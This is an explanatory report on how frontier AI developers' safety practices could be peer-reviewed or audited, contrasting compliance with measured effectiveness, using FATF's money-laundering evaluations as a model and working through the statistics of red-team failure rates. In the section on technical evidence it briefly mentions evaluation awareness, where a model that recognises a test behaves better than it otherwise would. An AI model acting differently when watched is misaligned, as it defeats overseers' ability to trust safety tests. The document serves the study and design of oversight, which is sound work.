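# Peer review of AI developers' safety: compliance on paper and measured effectiveness

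## Compliance, effectiveness and the kinds of assessor

In peer review of AI developers' safety, companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems of the day), or people on their staff, assess how well another such company keeps its systems safe. Since 2023 many of these companies have written safety rules for themselves, and governments have begun to add their own. Most of these rules are public, but it is much harder to find out whether a company follows them, or whether following them makes anyone safer. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes a gap in knowledge between the people who carry out a company's rules and nearly everyone else, including the company's own board and senior managers, its customers, rival developers and governments. Peer review is one possible way to narrow that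 gap.

### Three questions about one rule

An assessor can ask whether a safety rule is adequate (it would be good enough if the company followed it), whether the company complied with it, and whether it is effective (tests or events show that the safeguard produces its intended result).

Suppose a developer has a rule that a filter must screen requests to its model and block anyone who wants help making a pathogen. The rule is adequate if it covers every language, but not if it covers only English. Staff may follow the rule and run the filter for all customers, or they may switch it off for a favoured few. Knowing how good the rule is and whether staff follow it isn't enough to tell whether the model gives out dangerous advice. A filter that covers every language and runs for every customer may have a fault that lets disguised requests through. If the filter covers only English and staff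 keep switching it off, the model may still refuse requests for help with pathogens because of its training. The result can also be good or bad when staff ignore a good rule or obey a poor one, depending on how the model responds to the requests that reach it.

A rule judged adequate can fail even when it is faithfully followed, because assessors can't judge adequacy with hindsight. They judge a written design in advance, from what people then know about attackers and the model, and a later test or incident can overturn their judgement.

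The literature does not always distinguish between compliance, adequacy and effectiveness. Homewood and colleagues separate compliance reviews from adequacy reviews, but their adequacy reviews cover both the framework and how the company implements it, so effectiveness is not a separate category. Grouping adequacy with effectiveness is understandable, because both concern whether the risk is under control. But experts can reach a provisional answer about adequacy by reading the documents, while effectiveness has to be measured, which an assessor cannot do by reading alone.

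### What a safety framework contains

A safety framework is a developer's published rules on which dangerous capabilities to test for and which safeguards each level of capability requires. Most frameworks concern catastrophes from chemical or biological weapons, large cyberattacks, or loss of control over an AI system. Homewood and colleagues counted twelve companies with a framework in May 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

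Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a developer's safety framework must name the points in a model's life that trigger testing, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It must divide risk into measurable tiers, including at least one that no model has yet reached, and match safeguards to each tier. The developer must also forecast when a model will pass the highest tier reached so far, explain how outside advice affects its decisions, and assign responsibility for managing the risks.

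Homewood and colleagues describe three ways a reviewer can turn this kind of text into something checkable. The easiest is to grade each commitment as it stands, which leaves a lot to interpretation. The second is to break commitments into controls, which are specific measures that a reviewer can mark as present or absent. In their mock example, the objective is that a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe) stays accurate after release. The controls include two named staff members who monitor it, a quarterly review of threats and a meeting after each release. A reviewer could mark all of these as present even if the safety case is wrong. The third way is to grade the maturity of a company's processes. For a commitment to forecast dangerous capabilities, the lowest grade means little or no forecasting. The highest means consistently excellent forecasts whose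 accuracy a reviewer can recalculate, so this method checks results only at the upper end of the scale.

Vague rules are easy to comply with. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, described its own risk thresholds as "speculative", and Anthropic's 2025 framework said the company "may" seek outside expert advice before final decisions. A company could hardly break a rule that only says what it may do. Homewood and colleagues would replace such clauses with if-then commitments, which fix in advance the condition that triggers an action. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that if a company claims only that it thought about safety before release, confirming the claim is worth very little. They therefore want auditors to hold companies to outside standards as well as to the companies' own promises.

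### Who assesses

There are four basic arrangements. The table gives the usual pattern for each, and individual contracts and laws depart from it.

| | Who assesses | Who pays | What the assessor may see | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The developer's own staff | The developer | In principle, everything | The developer |
| Peer review | Other developers, or staff they lend | The reviewers' employers, or a body that the members fund | Whatever the developer agrees to show a competitor | Whoever the agreement names, which may be nobody |
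| Third-party audit | A body that is neither the developer nor a competitor | Often the developer, sometimes donors | What the contract or the law grants | The auditor, the developer or both, as the contract provides |
| Government inspection | A public authority | Taxpayers, or a levy on the industry | What the law lets it demand, or what the developer volunteers | The authority, within secrecy rules |

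Developers who assess their own systems know the most about them but are the least credible assessors. Brundage and colleagues find two weaknesses in self-assessment. More skill would help with the first, which is that developers cannot foresee every risk their systems create outside the company. It would not help with the second, which is that the company judging whether a model is safe enough also wants to ship it. This puts pressure on safety staff to narrow their tests or sign off early.

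Nuclear power has a working model of peer review, in which the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) organises reviews of power plants by people from other plants. Homewood and colleagues note that a plant may announce that a review took place, but the findings stay confidential. The only known case among AI companies is a joint pilot in 2025, in which Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models. Standing peer review is still a proposal. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) records that Elon Musk, the head of xAI, suggested in September 2026 that competing labs test one another's models before release. The nearest thing to an institution for this is a standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. No launch had been confirmed by 4 December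 2026.

For third-party work, Homewood and colleagues compare six kinds of firm. The large accounting firms have long experience of compliance reviews but little knowledge of frontier AI. Specialist evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, which test models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour, know frontier AI well but have little experience of compliance reviews. Homewood and colleagues therefore favour combining the two for any review beyond the most basic. None of the six is a rival developer. A rival would have the technical knowledge that accountants lack, but it is also the party to which a company would least want to show its trade secrets.

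An auditor that is independent of a company's competitors can still depend on the company it audits. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that METR takes no payment from AI companies, but has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of AI products give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Companies also control how much time evaluators get. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the Astra model before release, but got four. Under the voluntary standard that SecureBio follows, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work to fit the time it had.

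In principle, a government can demand what an auditor has to negotiate for, but much government testing so far has relied on developers' cooperation. Brundage and colleagues credit the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with finding problems before release that developers then fixed. But they doubt that governments can hire enough specialists or keep up with the technology. They propose that private auditors do most of the auditing while public authorities set the rules, accredit the auditors and punish negligent ones. Financial auditing works roughly this way, and they point out that it still failed at Enron and Wirecard, so dividing the work like this does not guarantee sound audits.

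### Documents, premises and models

The same kind of assessor can use different methods. In a desk review, the assessor works only from documents, public or confidential. In an on-site review, the assessor conducts interviews and inspects directly, either at the developer's premises or inside its systems. In model testing, the assessor gives the AI system tasks or questions and studies what it does.

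Homewood and colleagues sort the possible evidence into four tiers that roughly follow this order. Structural evidence, such as organisation charts and board minutes, shows how a company intends to govern itself. Procedural evidence, such as internal reports and approval emails, shows whether a process exists and whether staff used it on a given occasion. A desk review can cover both. It can partly establish compliance if it includes confidential documents, but public documents alone mostly show what the company intended.

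Operational evidence comes from interviews, meetings and walkthroughs, in which a reviewer follows a piece of work from start to finish. It can reveal that practice has drifted from the written procedure. Staff sometimes tell a reviewer things they have kept from their managers. They may also stay silent because they fear retaliation or will make money from a successful release, so interviews that reveal no problems are weaker evidence than they seem.

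Technical evidence includes system logs, the results of earlier tests and the reviewer's own tests of models and safeguards. Logs help reviewers assess compliance because they can show whether a filter was running. Apart from actual incidents, tests are the main source of evidence on effectiveness. However, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that test results are informative outside the test settings. Evaluators also worry about evaluation awareness, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would.

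Assessors who call their work an audit can differ greatly in how much they take on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to show these differences. At the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company. The second level, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more inside information and a view of the whole organisation. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues do not think the top two levels are feasible yet.

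### Where the requirements come from

Rules for developers now come from several sources besides company frameworks. These sources differ in whether they require a developer to produce documents, behave in a certain way or achieve a result.

| Source | Status | Main requirements | Documents, conduct or results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary route to complying with the binding AI Act | A framework, a report on each model, a risk decision before release, incident reports | All three, though the developer makes the first estimate of results |
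| California's SB 53 | State legislation | A published framework, adherence to it, reports of serious incidents | Documents and conduct |
| Illinois' SB 315 | State legislation | An independent audit every year from 2028 | Conduct, with an outsider checking |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, a board committee | Conduct, and results against the company's own intentions |

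The EU Code is the broadest. It applies to models that pose what EU law calls systemic risk, and a signatory may proceed with such a model only if it judges the risk acceptable. That judgement must include a safety margin for problems such as weak elicitation, where a test fails to bring out what a model can do. At least once a year after release, the developer must review whether its framework is adequate and whether the company has followed it. The EU's AI Office receives the unredacted framework. The European Commission's enforcement powers, which include demanding access to models and recalling them, began in August 2026. The Code also requires companies to give independent evaluators free access to their most advanced models and to have disclosure policies that normally allow publication within 30 business days.

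California's SB 53 covers a narrower range of risks than the Code. Brundage and colleagues compared the two and found that both deal fully with information security, but that the Code goes further on misuse and unintended behaviour. The Code also partly covers harms such as emotional dependence on AI systems, which SB 53 does not cover. A developer could therefore comply with SB 53 and still have no rule on a risk that an assessor in Europe would ask about.

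President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. Its wording comes closer to effectiveness than one might expect of a voluntary statement, because an outside auditor is to assess whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended" (text reproduced in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). However, the company decides what is intended, so the English-only filter from the earlier example would pass if it reliably blocked English requests. The Accord leaves common standards to future meetings among the companies, and it does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). Two signatories could therefore both report a successful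 audit after tests of very different difficulty.

None of this yet creates a general legal duty to let outsiders test a frontier model. NPR reported around the time of the Accord that no law required third-party evaluations, and the Illinois audits do not start until 2028. Australia may go further. Its government announced on 10 November 2026 that it would legislate to make frontier developers publish safety frameworks and allow independent evaluation of their models, backed by a new regulator and significant penalties. But according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), the announcement came without draft legislation, a start date or thresholds for which companies the law would cover.

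## How governments rate each other on money-laundering controls

Governments run the fullest working example of a peer review that grades compliance and effectiveness separately. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that sets standards for combating money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. According to FATF's *Consolidated assessment ratings*, 205 jurisdictions have committed to its main standard, a list of 40 Recommendations. In a mutual evaluation, officials from several countries grade another country's laws and institutions against the Recommendations, and separately grade how well its system works.

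FATF used to concentrate on countries' laws. According to its *Mutual Evaluations*, experience showed that having laws was not enough, so effectiveness is now the main part of an evaluation.

### The two scales

FATF assessors rate "technical compliance", which means having the required laws and institutions, for each of the 40 Recommendations. They rate effectiveness on 11 "Immediate Outcomes", goals that a working system should reach. The table's wording follows the methodology that FATF (2022) adopted for its current round.

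| Technical compliance | Meaning | Effectiveness | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | No shortcomings | High | The country achieves the outcome to a very large extent and needs minor improvements |
| Largely compliant | Only minor shortcomings | Substantial | It achieves the outcome to a large extent and needs moderate improvements |
| Partially compliant | Moderate shortcomings | Moderate | It achieves the outcome to some extent and needs major improvements |
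| Non-compliant | Major shortcomings | Low | It achieves the outcome barely or not at all and needs fundamental improvements |

As defined, the effectiveness scale is slightly less strict than the compliance scale, so grades in the same row are not equivalent. A country rated largely compliant has only minor gaps in its laws, while one rated substantially effective may still need moderate improvements.

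The 11 outcomes, in shortened form, are:

1. Authorities understand the country's risks of money laundering and terrorist financing, and they coordinate their policies.
2. The country exchanges information and evidence with other countries and helps them act against criminals and their assets.
3. Supervisors oversee banks, other financial firms and crypto-asset businesses, and these firms take preventive measures and report suspicious transactions.
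4. Supervisors and firms do the same in exposed trades outside finance, such as law, accountancy and estate agency.
5. Criminals cannot misuse companies and trusts, and authorities can find out who really owns them.
6. Authorities use financial intelligence in their investigations.
7. Authorities investigate and prosecute money laundering, and offenders receive effective punishments.
8. Authorities confiscate the proceeds of crime.
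9. Authorities investigate and prosecute the financing of terrorism, and offenders receive effective punishments.
10. Terrorists cannot raise, move or use funds.
11. People and organisations that spread weapons of mass destruction cannot raise, move or use funds.

Technical compliance covers only whether a country has passed the right laws and set up the right institutions. Banks' obedience to those laws counts towards effectiveness, under outcome 3, so an effectiveness rating mixes rule-following with results. A good rating on outcome 3 indicates that banks and their supervisors do what they should, but a lot of dirty money could still pass through the banks.

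### One evaluation from start to finish

A full evaluation takes up to 18 months. FATF first trains the country's officials in what they will have to demonstrate. The country then submits its own assessment of the risks it faces, along with information on its laws. Assessors start from that risk assessment but don't have to accept it. FATF's President appoints the assessors from a pool of trained experts, and the country has no say in the choice.

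The assessors spend about four months on a desk review of the laws. Recommendation 1, for example, requires countries to assess their risks and act on them. Under its criteria, a country should identify its risks, name an authority or mechanism to coordinate the work, keep the assessment up to date and pass the results to the agencies and businesses concerned. It should allocate resources according to risk, and require banks to document their own risk assessments and take stronger measures where they find higher risks.

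Assessors judge how well the country meets each criterion, then give one rating for the whole Recommendation. A single serious deficiency can make a country non-compliant even if it meets every other criterion, while a gap in a little-used part of the financial sector may hardly affect the rating. Only measures in force by the end of the on-site visit count towards the ratings, so pending bills don't affect them.

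Outcome 1 overlaps with much of Recommendation 1, but assessors ask whether the authorities understand the risks and have coordinated their response. A country could publish a careful report that names corruption as its largest source of dirty money, while its police still spend nearly all their time on small drug cases. It could meet most of the criteria of Recommendation 1 and still do badly on outcome 1. Assessors review the country's risk assessment instead of carrying out their own. They look at how rigorous the process was, whether the conclusions fit the evidence, and whether other credible sources point to something the country missed.

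These questions are hard to answer from documents, so the on-site visit focuses on effectiveness. The assessors decide beforehand which high-risk areas to spend most of their time on. During Canada's visit in November 2025, representatives of six FATF members and one regional body spent three weeks in the country. They held over 80 sessions with roughly 700 people from government and business, according to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault's *Canada's AML Report Card* (2026). The country bears the burden of proof throughout. FATF instructs that if the country does not produce the evidence, "assessors can only conclude that the system is not effective".

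After the visit, the assessors finish a draft report. The country can comment on it and meets the assessors face to face, and independent reviewers also read it, but the assessors alone decide which ratings to propose. They then defend the draft before the plenary, a meeting of FATF's members held three times a year. The country under review has no vote there. The other members can overrule a proposed rating only by consensus, so a single member that sides with the assessors can block a change.

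Countries across FATF's network then check the report for quality and consistency before FATF publishes it. The on-site visit to the United States took place in March 2026 (FATF, 2026). The plenary adopted the report at the end of October, and FATF published it on 1 December.

Follow-up begins when a country's report is published. Each country receives what FATF (2026) calls a roadmap of Key Recommended Actions and has three years to carry them out. Canada's roadmap has twelve actions. A country that misses the deadline faces a range of measures, and FATF may publicly raise concerns about it.

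The weakest countries go to a special review group. *Understanding the FATF* (2026), from the training company Institute for Financial Integrity, describes four routes to it. A country can be referred for its laws if it is rated partially compliant or worse on at least 20 of the 40 Recommendations, or on at least three of the six most important ones. It can also be referred for effectiveness if it is rated low on at least six outcomes, or low or moderate on at least nine with two or more of them low. The country then has a year to make progress. If it makes too little, FATF puts it on the public list of jurisdictions under increased monitoring, known as the grey list. A separate blacklist names the most serious cases, which after October 2026 were still Iran, North Korea and Myanmar, according to National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026).

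### Better laws than results

FATF published its first overall comparison of countries' compliance and effectiveness ratings in April 2022. By then, 120 jurisdictions had a completed evaluation from the round that began in 2013. The *Report on the State of Effectiveness and Compliance with the FATF Standards* (FATF, 2022) found that 76% of countries had satisfactorily implemented the FATF Recommendations in law and regulation, up from 36% in 2012. But 97% of the 120 jurisdictions had only low or moderate effectiveness at preventing money laundering and terrorist financing in the private sector, and only 10% had effective supervision.

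Comparing laws and results on the same subject is fairer. Criminals often hide money in companies whose real owners nobody can identify. About half of the jurisdictions (52%) had adequate laws and structures to prevent this, but only 9% were substantially effective at preventing it. FATF complained that many countries take a "tick box" approach, adopting laws without attending to results.

These figures probably overstate the gap somewhat. FATF updated the compliance ratings when a follow-up report recorded that a country had improved its laws, but it took the effectiveness ratings from the original evaluations, some of them years old. A country that passed an ownership law in 2019 and began to enforce it in 2020 could get credit for the law but not for the enforcement. However, assessors consider a country's laws when they judge effectiveness, which should bring the two ratings closer together.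 This makes the difference of 43 percentage points on ownership harder to dismiss.

Ratings also differ widely between groups of countries, which the averages don't show. On outcome 1, over 80% of FATF's own members, which are mostly large economies, received a substantial or high rating, compared with only 19% of the countries that belong solely to its regional bodies. FATF said this was because many governments had only recently written their risk assessments and had not had time to act on them. In October 2026, FATF's president reported that 84% of the outcomes assessed in the world's least developed countries had a low rating, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*.

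### The round that began in 2024

FATF now evaluates each country every six years, compared with every ten years on average in earlier rounds, according to FATF's *The 2022 and 2013 Methodologies for Assessing Technical Compliance*. Assessors must pay more attention to a country's major risks, so that it can't earn a good grade by winning easy cases in low-risk areas. The follow-up now concentrates on specific actions and a three-year deadline (FATF, 2022). FATF evaluates countries earlier if their last evaluation is old, their risks are high or their financial sector is large.

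FATF keeps the consolidated ratings in two tables, one for each methodology, last updated in May and June 2026. Adding them together would be misleading because assessors in the new round test laws against updated standards, and some of the outcomes they rate have changed. For example, the old method rated supervisors separately from the firms they supervise, while the new one rates them together but separates finance from other trades.

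FATF's report on Canada, published in September 2026, rated the country substantial on six outcomes and moderate on five. According to Legal 500's *A Passing Grade With Homework* (2026), Canada was partially compliant on four Recommendations and non-compliant on none. Singapore received seven substantial and four moderate ratings, according to Mothership's *S'pore improves on processes to counter financial crime since last review* (2026). FATF still wants major improvements on more than a third of the outcomes in both countries.

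The United States scored better on effectiveness than on technical compliance, the reverse of the usual pattern. It received a high or substantial rating on nine of the 11 outcomes but was compliant or largely compliant on only 30 of the 40 Recommendations, according to ABC Color's *El GAFI alerta de deficiencias contra el blanqueo en Estados Unidos* (2026). FATF nevertheless placed it in enhanced follow-up, while Canada is in the lighter regular category despite having fewer good effectiveness ratings. The number of outcomes on which a country does well evidently does not determine its follow-up category.

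The main American weakness is company ownership, and *FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft, 2026) reports a low rating on that outcome. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021 to make companies report their real owners, but the rules that implement it exempt Americans and companies formed in the United States. An assessor who read only the statute could easily have missed these exemptions.

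### Judgement, activity and crime

None of the ratings measures how much money criminals launder. *Global Surveillance of Dirty Money* (Halliday, Levi and Reuter, 2014) found that no international organisation had made a substantial effort to assess the costs or benefits of these controls. That study predates most of the current effectiveness ratings, but a 2018 article by the same researchers, *Can the AML system be evaluated without better data?*, still found minimal effort at evaluation in the social-science sense of finding out how well a policy achieves its goals.

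Ronald Pol (2018) argues in *Anti-money laundering effectiveness* that much of what FATF calls an outcome is really activity or output. The list above partly supports him. Outcomes 7 and 9 concern investigations, prosecutions and punishments, and outcome 6 concerns the use of intelligence, all of which could improve while laundering grows. Outcomes 10 and 11 describe real results, such as whether terrorists can move money, but assessors cannot observe transfers that nobody detected.

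The evaluation of the United States shows how hard it is to measure effectiveness. ABC Color reports that U.S. authorities won 6,441 convictions of individuals for money laundering between 2021 and 2025 and recovered more than $18 billion in criminal assets. Without an estimate of how many people laundered money and how much they moved, these figures can't be converted into a success rate. More convictions could mean better policing or more crime. TD Bank processed over $400 million for a laundering network without reporting it in time, and later paid about $3.1 billion in penalties. The evaluation presents the case as an enforcement success, but it is also evidence that prevention failed.

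Pol's 2020 article *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* went further, estimating that the controls have less than a 0.1% impact on criminal finances and that compliance costs more than a hundred times what authorities recover. These numbers deserve some caution because they depend on rough estimates of total criminal income. Money recovered is also a poor measure of deterrence, since a criminal who gives up on a scheme leaves nothing to seize. Still, the fact that Pol had to rely on such rough numbers supports Halliday, Levi and Reuter's complaint about the data.

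FATF concedes much of this in its documents. Its methodology states that assessing effectiveness "is not a statistical exercise" and that a high level of output doesn't always bring the desired result. FATF argues that raw data can support contradictory conclusions, and that countries' circumstances and methods of collecting statistics differ too much for simple comparison. It therefore wants assessors to combine numbers with other evidence and explain how they weighed them. The ministers of its member countries acknowledged in the *Declaration of the Ministers of the Financial Action Task Force* (April 2022) that not all countries had achieved effectiveness. FATF's president at the time also promised better data collection.

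This is a reasonable defence of expert judgement, since bad statistics would be worse than none, but a weaker defence of the ratings as a measure of protection against crime. FATF also claims that its evaluations work, citing the rise in technical compliance from 36% to 76%. Its pressure very probably contributed to that rise, but nearly every country belongs to the system, so there is no comparison group to show how much laws would have improved anyway. In any case, even FATF's harshest critics would expect it to produce better laws.

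### Bargaining between governments

Ratings that depend on judgement can be influenced by politics. The assessed country argues with the assessors in private before the plenary meets, and it can seek allies among the members who will vote. Some of this is useful, because assessors make mistakes about foreign legal systems. But an outsider who sees only the published report cannot easily tell whether the assessors corrected a mistake or gave in to pressure. The consensus rule gives some protection against pressure at the plenary, but none while the assessors are drafting.

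Evidence of bargaining over the ratings themselves is thin. The clearest public statement about political pressure concerns the grey list. In July 2021 India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, told members of his party that Pakistan was on the list because of India's efforts. His remark shows a government treating the list as an instrument of foreign policy. It doesn't prove that FATF bent its criteria, because he had reason to exaggerate and Pakistan did have real deficiencies. The Institute for Financial Integrity describes the process as apolitical by design. That is true of much of the procedure, but the design doesn't determine how members use it.

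### What AI companies could copy

Several of FATF's rules would transfer to AI companies with little change. The most useful may be that the burden of proof falls on the country under review. SecureBio cut back its tests of OpenAI's Astra model because it had too few days. Under a rule like FATF's, assessors would treat untested safeguards as unproven, which would give the company a reason to grant more time. FATF also doesn't let countries choose their own assessors or get credit for measures that aren't yet in force. Voluntary codes can count as evidence of effectiveness but cannot satisfy a technical compliance requirement. A reviewer of AI companies could treat promises of future safeguards the same way.

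Separate grades would help too, though a reviewer would do better than FATF by also separating whether staff follow the rules from whether the rules produce results. This separation is more practical for AI than for money laundering, because testers can send a filter thousands of forbidden requests and count the failures, whereas nobody can count undetected laundering.

AI companies would also need a common standard. Assessors can judge a country's laws against the 40 Recommendations because FATF's members agreed on them first. AI developers mostly write their own frameworks, and the vaguest are the easiest to satisfy, so if peers graded each company only against its own framework, the grades would not be comparable.

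Reviews of AI developers would also have to be faster and more frequent. In the American case, about nine months passed between the on-site visit and the published report, and the next evaluation may be six years away. That schedule is tolerable for a legal system, but a developer can replace its leading model several times in that period, so a report might describe safeguards on a product that nobody uses any more.

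A deeper difference is who does the assessing. FATF's assessors are government officials, and a British official who learns how Canada supervises its banks gains no commercial advantage. An AI developer reviewing a rival could profit from the trade secrets it saw, and would have other conflicts of interest too. FATF can also draw its assessors from a network of about 200 jurisdictions, whereas among a few leading AI developers, each reviewer would soon be reviewed by the company it had just graded.

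FATF can also list a failing country, and no comparable body can do this to an AI company. Much of the list's force comes from how others respond to it. Banks build FATF's findings into their own risk ratings, and they may put customers from a badly rated country through extra checks or turn them away. This gives local businesses a reason to press their government for reform. According to National Law Review, the grey list does not by itself oblige American banks to apply stricter checks to every customer with a link to a listed country, since the banks' duties come from domestic law. A group of AI companies that reviewed its members could publish a bad grade, but it would need customers, insurers, cloud providers or governments to act on that grade.

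### Certifying countries for AI

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes that states create an International AI Organization to certify jurisdictions that meet international standards of AI oversight. The organization would review governments and leave each country to oversee its own companies and projects. The proposal borrows from FATF and from the United Nations agencies for aviation and shipping.

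Participating states would penalise an uncertified jurisdiction by banning imports of goods whose supply chains include its AI. They could also stop exporting to it the inputs that AI developers need, such as specialised chips. To be certified, a state might have to enforce both bans. A country with weak oversight would then lose both customers and computing hardware, which is a stronger threat than extra checks by banks.

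This arrangement avoids much of the risk of rivals seeing one another's secrets, because the international assessors would mainly examine a regulator. Its weakness is that the assessors would have little direct contact with the AI systems. The organisation could certify a country whose regulator has good laws and competent staff, and a company there could still release a model with a broken filter. FATF's record suggests this risk is real, because many countries passed ownership laws but could not find the owners.

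The proposal also depends on states agreeing on minimum standards and on penalties that would fall on important trading partners. Some states with strong AI industries would be reluctant to submit them to such a body. If a leading AI power stayed outside, the members would have to choose between cutting off its products and making an exception for it. No such organisation exists, so the scheme has no record of its own to test these concerns against.

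## Measuring whether an AI safeguard works

When a rule requires a model to refuse serious help with biological weapons, an assessor can check compliance against a list of procedures. To measure the rule's effectiveness, the assessor has to send the product dangerous requests and count how often it helps, and that count is easy to misread.

### One rule, two ratings

The example below is invented, including both developers and all their results. A compliance checklist for the rule might have ten criteria:

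1. A written policy defines "serious help".
2. A named employee is responsible for the safeguard.
3. Outside biologists have reviewed the policy.
4. Staff have trained the model to refuse requests that the policy forbids.
5. A filter screens requests and answers.
6. Logs show that the filter runs for every customer.
7. Staff test each new version before release.
8. The tests cover every language in which the company sells the product.
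9. Staff review flagged conversations within two days.
10. Someone with no stake in sales approves each release.

The outcome measure is the share of dangerous test requests for which the product gives serious help. Before testing, the assessor has to decide what counts as serious help, who will grade the answers and which version of the product to test. Otherwise the developer could argue afterwards that an embarrassing answer didn't count as serious help.

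Suppose an assessor rates two developers both ways, drawing 1,000 requests for each from the same pool.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural criteria met | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Failed tests | 50 of 1,000 | 5 of 1,000 |
| Failure rate | 5% | 0.5% |
| 95% interval for the failure rate | 3.7% to 6.5% | 0.2% to 1.2% |

The 95% intervals show how far off the measured failure rates could be because of which requests the assessor happened to draw. The method used to calculate them captures the true rate in at least 95% of repeated samples. The intervals don't overlap, so chance is a very poor explanation for A's tenfold higher failure rate.

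The checklist shows that A carries out all its procedures, but A's safeguard still lets through about one dangerous request in 20, so a reader who saw only the checklist would pick the wrong company. A's staff may have trained the filter badly, or its policy may define serious help too narrowly.

B's product did much better, but suppose the four criteria B missed are the named employee, the outside review, the two-day deadline and the independent approval. Its good result applies to one version of the product, and nobody would be clearly responsible if the next did worse. A reader has good reason to prefer B's product today, but less reason to expect it to stay good.

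Averaging the two ratings would be a mistake. A would get 97.5% (the average of 100% and 95%) and B about 80%, so A would score much higher despite having ten times as many failures.

An assessor who picks harder requests will find more failures in the same product, so neither failure rate predicts how often real users will get dangerous help. Both rates also count all failures equally, although one complete answer could do more damage than 50 partial ones.

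A measured failure rate also depends on whether evaluators count prompts or responses. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's report on Claude 2. Anthropic found that four of 328 prompts produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal, which gives an interval of 0.3% to 3.1% for the failure rate per prompt. But users receive individual responses, and Anthropic had sampled five for each prompt. Readers cannot calculate the failure rate per response because Anthropic did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

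### What zero failures show

Suppose another product fails none of its 1,000 tests. If its true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the probability of no failures in n tests is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability drops to 5%. For large n, it is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

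For 1,000 tests the bound is 0.3%. At that rate, a million dangerous requests would lead to 3,000 failures, so a clean result may not be reassuring enough. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 independent tests without a failure. The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts.

A clean result can still be strong evidence against common failures. Kaur calculates that a clean result on 520 prompts, the size of one widely used public test set, should multiply the odds of a 0.5% failure rate over a 1% rate by about 14. For a rate of 0.05% over 0.1%, the factor is only 1.3. Tests of this size therefore provide little evidence about rare failures, and with biological weapons even a rare failure could be catastrophic.

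All of these figures assume independent tests, but testers often write a modest number of scenarios and then reword each one. Suppose the 1,000 tests are 20 variants of each of 50 scenarios, and results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.5. A model that refuses one variant will probably refuse the others, so each extra variant adds little information. The standard correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants per scenario and ρ is the correlation. Here the divisor is 10.5, which leaves an effective sample of about 95 tests. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of about 3%, ten times the original figure.

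This is a rough figure. Kaur warns against putting an effective sample size into a formula meant for independent tests and recommends modeling the correlation directly, for example with a beta-binomial model, in which each scenario has its own failure rate. With the same correlation, this model gives a bound of about 1.7%, which is lower than 3% but still more than five times the bound for independent tests.

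The same clustering would weaken the comparison between A and B. It would roughly triple the uncertainty in each failure rate, so an assessor could no longer quite rule out chance at the usual 95% level. The assessor would need new scenarios to fix this. More rewordings of the same 50 would hardly help, because even an unlimited number would never bring the effective sample above 100.

A model's answers also vary from one run to the next. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that single runs of a small Llama model agreed with the majority result of 20 runs 92.5% of the time. Three runs raised the agreement to 95%. A majority is a lenient standard for dangerous requests, though, because a model that helped in nine runs out of 20 would still count as refusing. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found that 81.7% of its combinations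 of prompt and model produced no failures in three attempts. A small group of prompts caused most of the failures, so a test that misses them will make a model look safer than it is.

Calculating a bound is even harder for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) gives bounds on the probability that an agent completes a dangerous task within a set number of attempts, but warns that these bounds hold only under assumptions that audits do not test.

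### What a second assessor adds

A second assessor can repeat the first one's work or try something different. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, separates these in a report on outside assessment. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes three purposes:

- **Confirmation** checks the developer's own assessment. The assessor may re-run the developer's tests, review whether they measure the right thing, or examine the reasoning that leads from the results to a decision.
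- **Robustness** work tests the developer's safety claims with methods that the assessor chooses. It includes trying to get past the safeguards as an attacker would.
- **Supplementation** adds outside expertise or staff to the developer's own assessment. A biologist might help design tests, for example, without checking anyone's conclusions.

Re-running developer A's tests could expose a mistake in the scoring, but it would not uncover a kind of request that A had never thought of. If all of A's tests were in English, a careful rerun would confirm a good result even if the safeguard failed in other languages. Reruns also need the exact prompts, the scoring rules and a nearly identical version of the model, and the Forum says that assessors often struggle to get all of these.

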